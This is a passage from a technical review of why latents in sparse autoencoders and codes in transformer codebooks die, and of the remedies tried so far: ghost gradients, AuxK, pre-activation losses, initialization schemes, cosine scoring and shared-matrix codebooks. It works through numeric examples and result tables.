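| Output scaled to half the residual's length | (0.21, 0.28) | (−0.28, 0.21) |
| Part of the residual still unexplained | (0.29, 0.22) | (0.78, 0.29) |
| Squared error before rescaling | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| First push on the pre-activation | Up | Down |

The second latent can still recover because its decoder column also receives a gradient, which turns the column toward the residual, (0.78, 0.29). Once the column is within 60 degrees of the residual, the gradient starts to push the pre-activation up. This fits Anthropic's more cautious wording that the model "tends to" receive a signal to increase the pre-activations.

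When many latents are dead, the exponential gives the most weight to those closest to firing. A latent with a pre-activation of −1 contributes about 55 times as much to the combined output as one at −5, and its gradient is larger by a similar factor. Latents far below zero therefore get only a weak signal.

The second pass roughly doubles the compute needed for training. Anthropic considered this worthwhile because more than half the latents in a very large SAE could die even with resampling. If compute is proportional to width, the break-even point is a death rate of one half. An SAE with 2 million latents, half of them dead, takes as much compute to train as one with 1 million latents trained with ghost gradients, and both have about 1 million live latents. If more than half the latents in the larger SAE die, the smaller SAE is the better choice.

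### How the verdict on ghost gradients changed

In January, Jermyn and Templeton reported that ghost gradients left very few dead latents and often none. With the same number of live latents, their SAEs performed as well as or better than those trained with resampling.

A month later, Anthropic reported a bug in its implementation. The code had marked every latent as dead for the first part of training, so the method had also been training latents that worked. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. One possible explanation is that training every latent on the residual from the start helped some of them learn a useful direction before the sparsity penalty made them inactive. The bug would then have kept some latents from dying, while the intended method could only revive them afterward.

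The February update also reported that ghost gradients, which had been a big improvement on one-layer language models, made little difference in early experiments on larger models. The team wrote that it did not have a good understanding of when or why the method helped.

In March, Anthropic reported that newer changes to its training, including bug fixes, had superseded several of its earlier improvements. It added notes to the January and February posts saying its views on ghost gradients had changed and referring readers to the March update.

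Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to replicate the January result and found that ghost gradients performed worse than resampling. Multiplying the added loss by the share of latents that were dead made the method competitive, but the team saw no compelling reason to switch.

The team's summary doesn't explain why this change helped, but the original design has an obvious weakness in step 5, which makes the added loss as large as the ordinary reconstruction loss even if only one latent is dead. A loss that large for so few latents could disturb weights that all latents share, such as the bias $b_{\text{pre}}$. If 100 of an SAE's 100,000 latents are dead, the modified version reduces the added loss to a thousandth of the size of the reconstruction loss.

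### AuxK

AuxK, which Gao and colleagues introduced for TopK SAEs in June 2024, keeps the central idea of ghost gradients and drops most of the steps. It also trains dead latents to reconstruct the residual, but it uses their ordinary values and only the strongest of them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2, \qquad \hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z_{\text{dead}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

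The vector $z_{\text{dead}}$ contains the values of the $k_{\text{aux}}$ dead latents with the highest pre-activations on the current token, and zeros everywhere else. Gao and colleagues usually set $k_{\text{aux}}$ to 512 and the weight α to 1/32. They choose a power of two near half the activation's dimension for $k_{\text{aux}}$, and report that training is not very sensitive to either setting.

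Suppose a TopK SAE with *k* = 2 has live latents for the first two axes of a three-dimensional activation, and a dead latent with the decoder column (0, 0, 1). On the activation (4, 3, 2), the live latents output 4 and 3, which leaves a residual of (0, 0, 2). If the dead latent's pre-activation is 0.5, then $\hat{e}$ is (0, 0, 0.5) and the auxiliary loss is 1.5², or 2.25. With a weight of 1/32, this adds about 0.07 to the total loss. Training can reduce the auxiliary loss by raising the dead latent's value toward 2.

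A value of 2 is still too low to be selected on (4, 3, 2). But on (4, 1, 2), it exceeds the second latent's value of 1, so the SAE selects the dead latent and it becomes live again. From then on, the ordinary loss trains it. AuxK therefore only has to make a latent's value high enough to be selected on some tokens that the live latents represent badly, even if it is still too low on typical tokens.

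AuxK increases training compute by only about 10%. Most of the compute in a TopK SAE goes to the pre-activations, which AuxK can reuse, and the extra decoding step adds little because it involves few latents. At large scale, the auxiliary loss was very occasionally an invalid number, so Gao and colleagues set it to zero in those cases to keep the run from collapsing.

To test what prevents dead latents, Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small, with and without AuxK and a "tied" initialization, which starts each encoder row parallel to its decoder column. With either technique or both, the number of dead latents rose sharply early in training and then generally declined. They attribute most of the reduction to the combination of the two, so AuxK accounts for only part of the low count in their largest SAE.

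The trained SAEs also had no ultralow-density cluster like the one Bricken and colleagues found. AuxK may have contributed, because a latent that fires less than once in 10 million tokens usually counts as dead and receives the auxiliary gradient. The lack of an L1 penalty is another likely reason.

SAEs can also have few dead latents without AuxK. Gao and colleagues resampled their ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 small four times during training, and these had about as few dead latents as their TopK SAEs, or fewer. Comparable ReLU SAEs on GPT-4 models also had few, but for those the team gradually increased the L1 penalty instead of resampling.

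### Results with AuxK in 2026

Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) provide a direct comparison in *Explanations that Transfer*. To explain the results of medical searches, they trained TopK SAEs on embeddings, single vectors that each summarize a whole document or search query. The embeddings from Google's Gemini model have 3,072 entries, and the SAEs have 9,216 latents. They count a latent as dead if no document or query in the training data activates it.

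| Active latents per embedding (*k*) | Dead without AuxK | Dead with AuxK |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2,713 (29%) | 38 (0.4%) |
| 128 | 1,296 (14%) | 184 (2%) |

These are averages over three runs. The 95% interval around 38 is ±116, so the runs must have varied widely. The reduction is still far larger than this variation. Without AuxK, even raising *k* to 256 left 374 latents dead.

The additional live latents did not improve search results. On the dataset used for training, search quality was about the same with and without AuxK. In ten comparisons on other medical datasets, search quality with AuxK was about the same in seven and lower in three. The largest drop was from 39.6 to 33.1 on a 100-point ranking score. Bouchacourt and Brison left AuxK out of their main models for this reason.

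A Matryoshka SAE needs a modified auxiliary loss because its first group of latents must reconstruct the activation without help from later groups. In tests on artificial data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true features best overall but did worse when allowed few latents per sample, a drop they attribute to dead latents. A separate auxiliary loss for each nested dictionary reduced the number of dead latents but did not eliminate them.

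The losses are probably separate because the full SAE's residual is the wrong target for a dead latent in the first group. Suppose the first group alone leaves a residual of length 10, and all the groups together leave one of length 1. Standard AuxK would train the latent only on the final residual, which leaves out most of what the first group fails to reconstruct.

Readers comparing results should check the formula as well as the name. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) say in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* that they use "Ghost Grads", but the formula in their appendix of that name is AuxK's, with 512 dead latents, a weight of 1/32 and 10% more compute. They found that the method prevented the number of dead latents from growing and helped ReLU SAEs separate the different meanings of a word, so these results are evidence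 for AuxK. The clearest signs of the original ghost gradients are an exponential activation and a doubling of training compute.

### The pre-activation loss

Ghost gradients and AuxK both wait until a latent has been silent for millions of tokens. In January 2025, Anthropic described a loss that acts on every latent whenever it is inactive. It is designed for JumpReLU SAEs, with $\theta_i$ as the threshold of latent *i*:

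$$\mathcal{L}_P = \lambda_P \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_i - u_i)\,\|d_i\|_2, \qquad \lambda_P = 3 \times 10^{-6}.$$

The loss is zero for an active latent and, for an inactive one, grows with the pre-activation's distance below the threshold. Gradient descent can reduce the loss by raising the pre-activation, lowering the threshold or shrinking the decoder column. The gradient on the pre-activation is equally strong at any distance below the threshold, whereas ghost gradients are stronger for latents that are already close to firing.

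Anthropic's published formula uses the latent's output instead of the pre-activation $u_i$ used in the version above. An inactive latent always outputs zero, so the formula as published would mostly lower thresholds and shrink decoder columns. The name "pre-act loss" suggests that Anthropic meant the pre-activation.

The coefficient has to be tiny because latents are inactive most of the time. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 receives a reconstruction gradient on that token and a gradient from this loss on the other 99,999. With a larger coefficient, the gradients from this loss would overwhelm the reconstruction gradient. Anthropic recommends scaling the coefficient down from those of the other loss terms by roughly the fraction of tokens on which a typical latent is active.

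Even so, the loss can revive dead latents fairly quickly. A latent far below its threshold gets no gradient from any other term, and Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so the latent's encoder bias rises by about the learning rate at each step, almost regardless of the loss's coefficient. With Anthropic's default learning rate of 0.0002, the bias would rise by 1 in about 5,000 steps.

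If the loss uses pre-activations, it should also help always-negative latents, which AuxK can't help. The gradient on an encoder row is proportional to the average activation over the tokens where the latent is inactive. When activations share a large offset, this gradient turns the row toward the offset, as these latents need in order to fire.

The drawback is that the loss does not depend on what the SAE reconstructs badly. It only gets dead latents to fire, and the reconstruction loss must then train them to represent something useful. It also pushes all dead latents in much the same direction, so many could come back as near-duplicates.

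Anthropic called the loss "extremely helpful" against dead latents but gave no counts, and it had not tested every part of its training setup separately. The closest comparison with AuxK comes from Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*. They trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B, with 32,768 latents for each of the model's 36 layers. These relatives of SAEs predict the outputs of a model's MLP blocks from their inputs, and one latent can contribute to several layers. After training, 41.2% of latents were dead in a JumpReLU version with Anthropic's loss, compared with 3.0–3.2% in three TopK versions with AuxK.

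Much of this gap could have other causes. The JumpReLU version also had a sparsity penalty, and Zhuo and colleagues found that many latents died if the penalty reduced activity too quickly. The TopK versions had no such penalty. They also started with 3,600 active latents per token and reduced this to 360 over the first quarter of training, so many more latents received gradient early on. A fair test would apply both losses to the same kind of SAE.

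| | Ghost gradients | AuxK | Pre-activation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents trained | All that are silent for 2 million tokens | Usually the strongest 512 of those silent for 10 million tokens | Every latent, whenever it is inactive |
| Goal | Match the direction of the residual | Reconstruct the residual | Reach the firing threshold |
| Weight | Equal to the reconstruction loss | 1/32 | 3 in a million |
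| Extra cost | About 100% | About 10% | Probably very low |
| Effect on always-negative latents | Weak if they are far below zero | None | Probably strong |

### Auxiliary losses and usage penalties for codebooks

The term "auxiliary loss" means something different in work on transformer codebooks. Tamkin and colleagues use it for the reconstruction term that keeps their code vectors from growing too long. Only selected codes receive its gradient, so it cannot revive a dead code.

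The codebook losses closest to those for dead latents are usage penalties, which reward a model for spreading its selections over more codes. One of the two extra terms that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues add to their codebooks has this purpose. A common version replaces the hard choice of a code with a soft one. For an activation *a*, code *i* receives the share

$$p_i(a) = \frac{e^{-\|a - c_i\|^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-\|a - c_j\|^2/\tau}},$$

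where the temperature τ controls how evenly the shares are spread. Averaging over a batch gives $\bar{p}_i$, the soft usage of each code, and the penalty is

$$\sum_i \bar{p}_i \ln \bar{p}_i.$$

This is the negative entropy, so it is lowest when all codes have equal soft usage. Because every code's soft usage is above zero, even a code the model never selects receives gradient.

The earlier k-means example shows the trade-off in choosing a temperature. The activations are (4, 0), (4, 2), (0, 4) and (2, 4). Codes 1 and 2 have settled at (4, 1) and (1, 4), and code 3 is dead at (−2, −2).

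| Position of code 3 | Temperature | Soft usage of code 3 | Actual selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, −2) | 1 | Less than 0.00000001% | 0 |
| (−2, −2) | 10 | 1.1% | 0 |
| (2.5, 2.5) | 10 | 35% | 0 |

At a temperature of 1, code 3's share is so small that it gets almost no gradient. At a temperature of 10, the penalty can pull it toward the data. But if it reaches the average of the four activations, (2.5, 2.5), soft usage is almost even, with 35% for code 3 and 32.5% for each of the others. The penalty is then near its minimum, yet code 3 remains dead because it still isn't selected for any activation. Lowering the temperature during training should help, because soft usage then more closely matches the actual selections.

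Equal usage may also be the wrong goal for language. With 10,000 codes and *k* = 8, it would make each code active on one token in 1,250, but a concept that occurs once in a million tokens is 800 times rarer. A strong usage penalty would tend to pull that concept's code toward more common material and split frequent concepts among several codes. AuxK does not push latents toward equal usage, so a revived latent can fire as rarely as its concept occurs, provided it fires often enough not to be counted as dead.

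### Could AuxK work for codes?

Researchers could in principle adapt AuxK to a transformer codebook. After the model selects *k* codes, the loss would train the dead codes most similar to the residual to reconstruct it. Judging from how the two methods work, this would help because dead codes would receive gradient at every batch, so they could follow the activations as the network changes.

The main difficulty in applying AuxK to a codebook is that a single vector determines both when a code is selected and what it adds. In an SAE, AuxK can train a latent's encoder row to respond to a kind of activation and, separately, train its decoder column to supply the residual, the part of the activation missing from the reconstruction. A code trained to match the residual would still have to be selected by its similarity to the whole activation.

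In the earlier codebook example with *k* = 2, the codes (3, 0) and (0, 3) reconstruct the activation (4, 3) as (3, 3), leaving a residual of (1, 0). A dead code trained to equal this residual would have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the activation, the same as (3, 0) and higher than the 0.6 of (0, 3). The model would then select (3, 0) and (1, 0), whose sum is (4, 0). This would revive the dead code but raise the squared error from 1 to 9.

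The idea looks more promising with more codes per token. Suppose eight perpendicular codes of equal length together account for 80% of an activation's squared length, and the residual is perpendicular to all of them. Each code has a cosine similarity of about 0.32 with the activation. A new code equal to the residual would have a similarity of about 0.45, so the model would select it in place of one of the eight, and the selected codes would then account for 90% of the squared length.

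Real codes overlap, so results would probably fall between these two cases. A safer version of the loss would compute the reconstruction after the dead code replaces a live one, and train the dead code only on activations where the swap reduces the error. With *k* = 1, the replacement code has to represent the whole activation alone, so the loss should train it on badly reconstructed activations instead of on their residuals. This would be a gradual form of the error-based restarts that other codebooks already use.

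## Preventing dead units through initialization and scoring

Resampling and AuxK act on units that have already died. Researchers have also tried to keep units from dying, either by choosing better starting weights or by changing how the model scores each unit against the activation.

### Starting weights for SAEs

Tied initialization starts each latent's encoder row parallel to its decoder column, so the latent fires on activations that its column can help reconstruct. Suppose nothing has been reconstructed yet, so the whole activation *x* is still unexplained. A latent with value *z* and a unit-length column *d* then changes the squared error by

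$$z^2 - 2z\,(d \cdot x).$$

If the encoder row equals the decoder column, then $d \cdot x = z$ and the error falls by *z*² every time the latent fires. If the row and column are unrelated, $d \cdot x$ is negative about half the time, and the error rises by *z*² on average. For example, a latent with the row (1, 0) has a value of 4 on the activation (4, 3). With the column (1, 0), it lowers the squared error from 25 to 9. With the column (0, −1), it raises the error to 65, so training pushes the latent's value down and may silence it.

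Gao and colleagues combined tied initialization with AuxK and credited the two methods with most of their reduction in dead latents. In April 2024, Anthropic published a recipe for ReLU SAEs that uses tied initialization without AuxK, resampling or ghost gradients. With this recipe, fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, measured over 10 million samples. Adding resampling or ghost gradients did not lower the loss further.

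The recipe has other features that could keep latents alive. The sparsity penalty starts at zero and rises to full strength over the first 5% of training, so latents have time to learn useful directions before the penalty can push their values to zero. The decoder columns can have any length, and the penalty multiplies each latent's value by the length of its column. Anthropic considered this the most important change from its 2023 setup, but it did not test every choice separately, so the contribution of tied initialization is unknown.

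The low death rate may not extend to the widest SAEs. Anthropic had used the recipe on SAEs with up to several million latents. Later in 2024, Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained a 34-million-latent SAE, presumably with a similar recipe, and 65% of its latents were dead.

One possible reason is that a tied start gets worse with width. If *m* latents have random columns of length *c*, and about half of them fire, the initial reconstruction is roughly

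$$\frac{m c^2}{2n}\,x,$$

where *n* is the number of entries in the activation. With *n* = 512 and *c* = 0.1, the reconstruction is about 1.3 times the activation for 131,072 latents, but about 10 times for a million. Training must then begin by shrinking nearly every latent. Anthropic noted that the initial error grew with width and suspected that this could cause problems in very wide SAEs.

Anthropic's January 2025 recipe corrects for width by multiplying the tied encoder weights by *n*/*m*. Anthropic also introduced a way to set the encoder biases, which is to run a sample of data through the SAE and choose each bias so that its latent fires on a fraction 10,000/*m* of the tokens. About 10,000 latents then fire on each token at the start, whatever the width. With a million latents, each fires on 1% of tokens, or about 300 times in the first batch of 32,768.

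This bias rule should prevent a shared offset from leaving latents dead before training. Suppose an offset shifts one latent's pre-activations to an average of −10 and another's to +10, both with a standard deviation of 1. Ignoring the JumpReLU threshold, biases of about 7.7 and −12.3 would make each latent fire on 1% of tokens. Mean-centering removes the same offset by adjusting one shared bias, but it doesn't equalize the spread of the pre-activations. The bias rule also gives latents whose pre-activations vary little a chance to fire, which could help on low-rank activations such as Evo1's.

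Anthropic considers the bias rule important for avoiding dead latents, but the same recipe also includes the pre-activation loss, so the effect of the bias rule alone is unknown.

### Keeping the encoder and decoder aligned

A tied start doesn't stop the encoder row and decoder column from drifting apart later. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, prevent this by requiring $w_i \cdot d_i = 1$ throughout training, where $w_i$ is the latent's encoder row and $d_i$ its decoder column. They train a free vector $A_i$ and compute the row from it:

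$$w_i = A_i + \frac{1 - A_i \cdot d_i}{\|d_i\|^2}\,d_i.$$

For example, if $A_i$ is (1, 0) and $d_i$ is (0.6, 0.8), the row is (1.24, 0.32), and its inner product with the column is 1. The row can still differ from the column, so the latent can stay inactive on activations that resemble its column but belong to other latents.

The value of 1 comes from the case where a single latent without biases reconstructs an activation perfectly, which requires its row and column to have an inner product of 1. In ordinary SAEs, Brzozowski and Chung found that these products form two groups, one near 1 and one near 0. Latents with higher products were more likely to reappear in a separately trained SAE and tended to be easier to interpret.

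In standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents, about 20% of latents were dead, but aligned training reduced this to nearly zero on both Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. It had a similar effect in TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents. It also worked with p-annealing, which gradually replaces the L1 penalty with one closer to a count of active latents. On Pythia, p-annealing alone left about 27% of latents dead, and adding aligned training reduced this to nearly zero.

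The constraint does not guarantee that latents stay active, although Brzozowski and Chung say it prevents them from entering the inactive state. The encoder bias is still free, so a latent with a bias of −10 stays inactive unless $w_i \cdot x$ exceeds 10. The constraint makes one kind of failure harder. Latents in the ultralow-density cluster share nearly the same encoder direction but have unrelated decoder columns, so most of their encoder-decoder inner products should be close to zero. Aligned training rules out such latents unless their encoder rows or decoder columns are very long.

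### Cosine scoring

An ordinary encoder computes an inner product, which depends on the lengths of the encoder row and the activation as well as the angle between them. On the activation (4, 3), the row (3, 0) scores 12 and the row (0.8, 0.6) scores only 5, even though the second row points in the same direction as the activation. A TopK SAE that selects one latent would choose the first. Latents with long rows can therefore be selected on many tokens and keep other latents from being selected.

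Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, replace the inner product with

$$s_i(x) = e^{b}\,\|x_c\|^{a}\cos(x_c, w_i) + b_{\text{enc},i}.$$

Here $x_c$ is the activation minus the SAE's shared bias, and *a* and *b* are learned. When *a* = 0, the activation's length has no effect on the score, and when *a* = 1, the score is an inner product with a unit-length row. In the main experiment, *a* settled at about 0.26. A variant gives each latent its own *a* and *b*.

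The SAEs use BatchTopK, which keeps the largest values across a whole batch instead of a fixed number per token. The table shows the share of dead latents after 50 million tokens without AuxK. The cosine SAEs use separate exponents on Qwen3-8B and a single exponent on Gemma-2-2B.

| Model and layer | Latents | Dead, standard | Dead, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, layer 9 | 16,384 | 61.0% | 41.1% |
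| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 16,384 | 82.8% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 27 | 16,384 | 78.3% | 28.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 7 | 9,216 | 54.2% | 0.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 9,216 | 68.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | 9,216 | 60.2% | 0.0% |

Cosine scoring nearly eliminated dead latents on Gemma but left many on Qwen. At layer 18 of Qwen, the version with a single exponent had 85.3% dead latents, slightly more than the standard SAE. The Gemma result is also less certain because a cosine SAE with a single exponent had 41% dead latents in another experiment on layer 13, with the same number of latents and training tokens. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

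With AuxK on, almost no latents were dead in either kind of BatchTopK SAE. Cosine scoring still made single latents better at identifying labeled concepts, so its benefits don't come only from keeping more latents alive.

Two further experiments are relevant to why latents die. Both use layer 18 of Qwen, AuxK and 65,536 latents, but select the active latents separately for each token. AbsTopK selects the latents with the largest absolute values.

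| Score | Dead, TopK | Dead, AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Inner product | 91.7% | 92.4% |
| Inner product with unit-length rows | 80.5% | 0.0% |
| Cosine | 6.1% | 6.2% |

Naihin and Stambler conclude that unequal row lengths cause the deaths. This fits the AbsTopK results, but with TopK, equalizing row lengths still left 80.5% of latents dead. The length of the activation must matter too. It scales every latent's inner product on a token equally, so it can't change the latents' order before biases are added, but it could affect training because longer activations produce larger errors and gradients.

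A poorly designed cosine score can kill latents. Without a learned scale, 97% of latents died because scores between −1 and 1 were far too small to reconstruct activations with a norm of about 400. Giving each latent an independent exponent was also unstable. At layer 27 of Qwen, about 43,000 of 65,536 latents died within 500 steps as the exponents of a few others grew and those latents took over the high-norm activations. Writing each exponent as a shared value plus an individual adjustment reduced the final share of dead latents from 83.4% to 0.4%.

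### Why the standard SAEs had so many dead latents

Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tested, but 54–83% of latents died in the standard SAEs above. Most of this apparent conflict comes from the training setup, because Naihin and Stambler turned AuxK off as a stress test. With AuxK on, their standard BatchTopK SAE on Qwen also had almost no dead latents.

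A shared offset in the activations is unlikely to explain why latents died without AuxK. Naihin and Stambler initialize the shared bias to the geometric median of the activations, which should remove most of the offset on typical tokens. Their latents therefore probably died during training rather than starting out dead. Counting dead latents before the first training step would test this.

Short training doesn't fully explain the deaths either. After 500 million training tokens without AuxK, the cosine SAE at layer 27 of Qwen had 2.39 times as many live latents as the standard SAE. The two SAEs had the same width, so at most 42% of the standard SAE's latents were live.

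The standard SAE may have been especially prone to unequal row lengths because its encoder rows started at a tenth of the length of the decoder columns, whereas the cosine SAE's started at full length. Growing by 0.1 doubles a row's inner products if it starts at length 0.1, but raises them by only 10% if it starts at length 1. Small early differences in the standard SAE could therefore determine which latents activate.

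The TopK results are harder to reconcile, because 91.7% of latents died even with AuxK, and Simon and colleagues also use TopK. Width could be part of the reason, since tripling the number of latents from about 16,000 to 49,000 raised the death rate from 77% to 89% in an experiment on layer 27 of Qwen. Very long activation vectors could be another. Training autoencoders with both recipes on the same layer would show how much the choice of model matters.

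### Better starting points for codes

Initializing a codebook with k-means is the obvious counterpart to a good SAE initialization, but it did not help Tamkin and colleagues. Experiments on image models suggest that a good initialization helps only if the codes can also follow the activations as they change during training.

VQGAN is an image model that represents pictures as sequences of codes. An earlier version used 11.2% of its codes when it had 16,384 and 1.9% when it had 100,000. In *Scaling the Codebook Size of VQGAN to 100,000*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2024) made 100,000 codes by using k-means to group features from CLIP, a pretrained image model. They then froze the codes and trained one linear layer, called a projector, that maps all of them into the space of the encoder's outputs. The new version used 99.9% of its codes.

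The experiments that change one part at a time show what matters:

| Starting codes | Codes trained | Projector | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP features | No | No | 3.9% |
| CLIP features | No | Yes | 99.9% |
| CLIP features | Yes | Yes | 99.1% |
| Random | No | Yes | 5.4% |

K-means made little difference to utilization, which was still 99.8% when the CLIP features were chosen at random. The projector was essential, partly because CLIP's features and the encoder's outputs occupy different spaces, so the frozen codes would be unlikely to match the data without it.

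### Moving all codes together

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Representation Collapse in Vector Quantized Models with One Linear Layer*, achieved full utilization without pretrained features. Their method, SimVQ, starts with frozen random vectors $q_i$ and trains a single matrix *W*, so that code *i* is $q_i W$. If an activation selects code *k* and leaves an error *e*, a gradient step of size η on *W* moves every code *j* by

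$$\eta\,(q_j \cdot q_k)\,e.$$

A code therefore moves even if no activation selects it, unless its vector is perpendicular to the selected one.

In the earlier k-means example, the activations are (4, 0), (4, 2), (0, 4) and (2, 4), and the codes start at (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−2, −2). If *W* starts as the identity matrix and η = 0.25, an update averaged over the four activations moves codes 1 and 2 to (3, 0.5) and (0.5, 3), exactly as in the ordinary method. But it also moves code 3 to (−3.5, −3.5), farther from the data. If code 3 had started at (1, 1), where it would also be unused, it would have moved to (1.75, 1.75), closer to all four activations.

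A shared matrix can stretch and rotate the codebook, but it can't shift all the codes in one direction. It helps codes that lie on the same side as the data and can hurt those on the opposite side. In a full model, the encoder is also training, so its outputs can spread out toward the codes. This may be why the problem in the example doesn't prevent full use of the codebook in practice.

On images, SimVQ used 100% of its codes with codebooks of both 65,536 and 262,144 codes, and reconstruction improved as the codebook grew. An ordinary VQGAN used only 1.4% of 65,536 128-dimensional codes, the same codebook size and dimension at which SimVQ used them all. On speech, SimVQ's utilization ranged from about 95% to 100%. When the codes and the matrix trained together, a two-dimensional simulation collapsed, but the full image model still used every code, with slightly worse reconstruction.

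It is unclear why random frozen codes worked so well here but gave only 5.4% utilization in the CLIP experiments. One difference is that the CLIP projector usually maps codes to 8 dimensions, while SimVQ keeps 128. The random codes may also have started at different lengths. The gradient on the matrix is proportional to the length of the selected $q_k$, so the matrix would learn slowly if these vectors were very short.

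*ESDCodec* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) later applied the method to a codebook of 16,384 codes for compressed speech. Replacing the method with an ordinary codebook raised the word error rate from 4.18% to 4.43%, but the paper does not report how many codes were live.

In a transformer codebook, a shared matrix would let unused codes follow the activations as the network changes, but it could also make the codes less interpretable. If the vectors it transforms stay frozen, a code can't move toward one rare concept without moving the others, so codes may end up spread across the space instead of settling on groups of similar activations. Training the vectors too would reduce this problem but might let some codes die again.

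### Why cosine matching didn't save the TokFSM codes

Cosine scoring left almost no dead latents in the main Gemma experiments, but about 93% of the codes in the TokFSM codebooks are dead, even though these codebooks also rank units by angle, using cosine similarity. Cosine scoring helps SAEs by removing the advantage of latents with long encoder rows. Codebooks that match by cosine similarity never had that problem, but their codes can still go unused for other reasons.

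| | Gemma SAE | TokFSM codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 9,216 | 10,000 per codebook |
| Active units per token | 80 on average | 1 |
| Activations during training | Fixed | Changing |
| Angle measured from | A learned center | The origin |
| Data | Web text | Sequences from a 100-state machine |

Selecting one code at a time (*k* = 1) can make codes more likely to die, because only the best-matching code gets gradient. Wang and colleagues found higher death rates in SAEs at low *k*, which supports this explanation. But selecting a single code doesn't make dead codes inevitable. TokFSM's training batches contain 65,536 tokens, enough to select each code more than six times per batch if use were even. SimVQ also selects one code at a time and has only about one selection per code in each batch, yet it uses all its codes.

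The Gemma activations stay fixed, but the TokFSM transformer trains along with its codes, so its activations change. It also uses a constant learning rate without a warmup, which Huh and colleagues found could lead to collapse. The closest comparison comes from image models. Zhu, Li and colleagues tested a VQGAN that normalizes codes and encoder outputs before matching them, so the nearest code is the one with the highest cosine similarity. It used only 1.4% of its codes when each code had 128 dimensions, the same as without normalization, but 100% when each had 8.

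The image result shows that cosine matching alone doesn't prevent collapse, even when the data are varied. TokFSM's MLP codes also have 128 entries. But the image experiment doesn't separate the effect of a changing encoder from the effect of badly placed codes in many dimensions. Tamkin and colleagues trained a version of TokFSM with attention codebooks and a frozen transformer, and the share of valid state transitions fell from 96% to 58%. Counting the live codes in that version would test the encoder's effect more directly.

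The first MLP block receives only single digits, so it has few concepts to represent, which is almost certainly why it has so few live codes. Tamkin and colleagues identify 100 possible states and 686 combinations of a state and the digit that follows it. A codebook with exactly one code for each would have 786 live codes and be 92% dead. The second and third MLP blocks are surprisingly close to this, with 1,027 and 943 live codes.

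But a lack of concepts can't explain all the dead codes. One attention head uses 3,071 codes, so the data can support many more than 786. The codebooks also make the model much less accurate, and several states share a code in later layers while thousands of codes are unused. Some of the lost accuracy may come from passing on only one code at a time, but at least some of the dead codes could probably have been useful.

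The cosine SAE subtracts a learned bias before measuring angles, but the codebook doesn't, so an offset shared across activations could leave most of its codes unselected. Nobody seems to have measured this offset in TokFSM. Subtracting the average activation before matching and adding it back afterward would be an easy way to test whether it matters.

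## Whether a dead unit is a missing concept

If 90% of the codes in a codebook are dead, it is tempting to conclude that a reader sees only a tenth of the concepts the codebook could have shown. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. A live unit stands for at most about one concept.
2. A dead unit stands for none.
3. If the dead units were live, they would stand for further concepts that the model uses.

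That a dead unit stands for nothing is close to true by definition. The other two claims depend on the model and the data.

### Live units and concepts rarely match one to one

Some live units don't stand for any concept that people can name. In TokFSM, the 100-state machine, Tamkin and colleagues found codes with no discernible pattern. Most codes in their one-layer models made sense to them, but many in the 24-layer model did not. A summary on the Stanford AI Lab blog leaves open whether more human effort or better training would make those codes readable.

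A unit can also stand for several concepts. An SAE latent can do this through how strongly it activates, because later weights can respond differently to different ranges of the same direction. In an example from Tamkin and colleagues, *x* is the distance along a direction and the network compares *x*, 2*x* − 1 and 5*x* − 7. The first is largest when *x* is below 1, the second when *x* is between 1 and 2, and the third when *x* is above 2, so one direction can signal three things. A code is either active or inactive, so it can't represent different concepts by strength, but it can still respond to several unrelated inputs.

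A single concept is also often spread across several codes or latents. In the Wikipedia model, Tamkin and colleagues found 18 codes for video games in only four attention heads. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched SAE latents to attributes that people had marked in pictures of birds. In all four SAE designs, a group of latents matched an attribute better than any single latent did.

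Sparsity can add to the mismatch. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that representing two properties together with one latent activates fewer latents than representing each with its own. An SAE might therefore have a latent for red triangles and none for red. The survey also repeats a warning from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, that many latents probably overlap and that 30 million latents would not amount to 30 million features.

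*Beyond SAEs* (2026) measures utilization by subtracting both dead and duplicate units from the total. If 2,000 of 10,000 latents are dead and another 3,000 are duplicates, the score is 50%, although 80% are live. Reviving a dead latent as a copy of a live one would not change the score.

### Dead codes may have helped the live ones

A reader learns what a unit stands for from the examples that activate it, and a dead unit has none. But a working unit can appear dead if its concept is too rare to show up in the sample.

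The dead units may still have been useful. Starting with more codes than the model needed gave better accuracy, which Tamkin and colleagues take as a hint that dead codes play some role in training. They give no figures for this comparison, and their published TokFSM results don't isolate the effect of codebook size, because the models with different codebook sizes also differ in *k* or in where the codebooks are placed.

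Better evidence comes from dictionary learning, the older field from which SAEs descend. In *Recovery and Generalization in Over-Realized Dictionary Learning*, Sulam, You and Zhu (2020) generated data from 70 known directions in a 50-dimensional space, combining three directions in each example. They trained dictionaries of 70 to 500 entries on 300 examples. Although 70 entries are enough to describe the data perfectly, somewhat larger dictionaries came closer to the true directions. Recovery got worse again once the dictionary was too large for the amount of data.

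As with codes, the extra entries probably help by giving training more starting points. Sulam and colleagues cite a similar result for k-means, where starting with more random centers than there are clusters helps find the true clusters. They also show how to extract a dictionary of the original size afterward, which recovers the true dictionary better than training at that size from the start.

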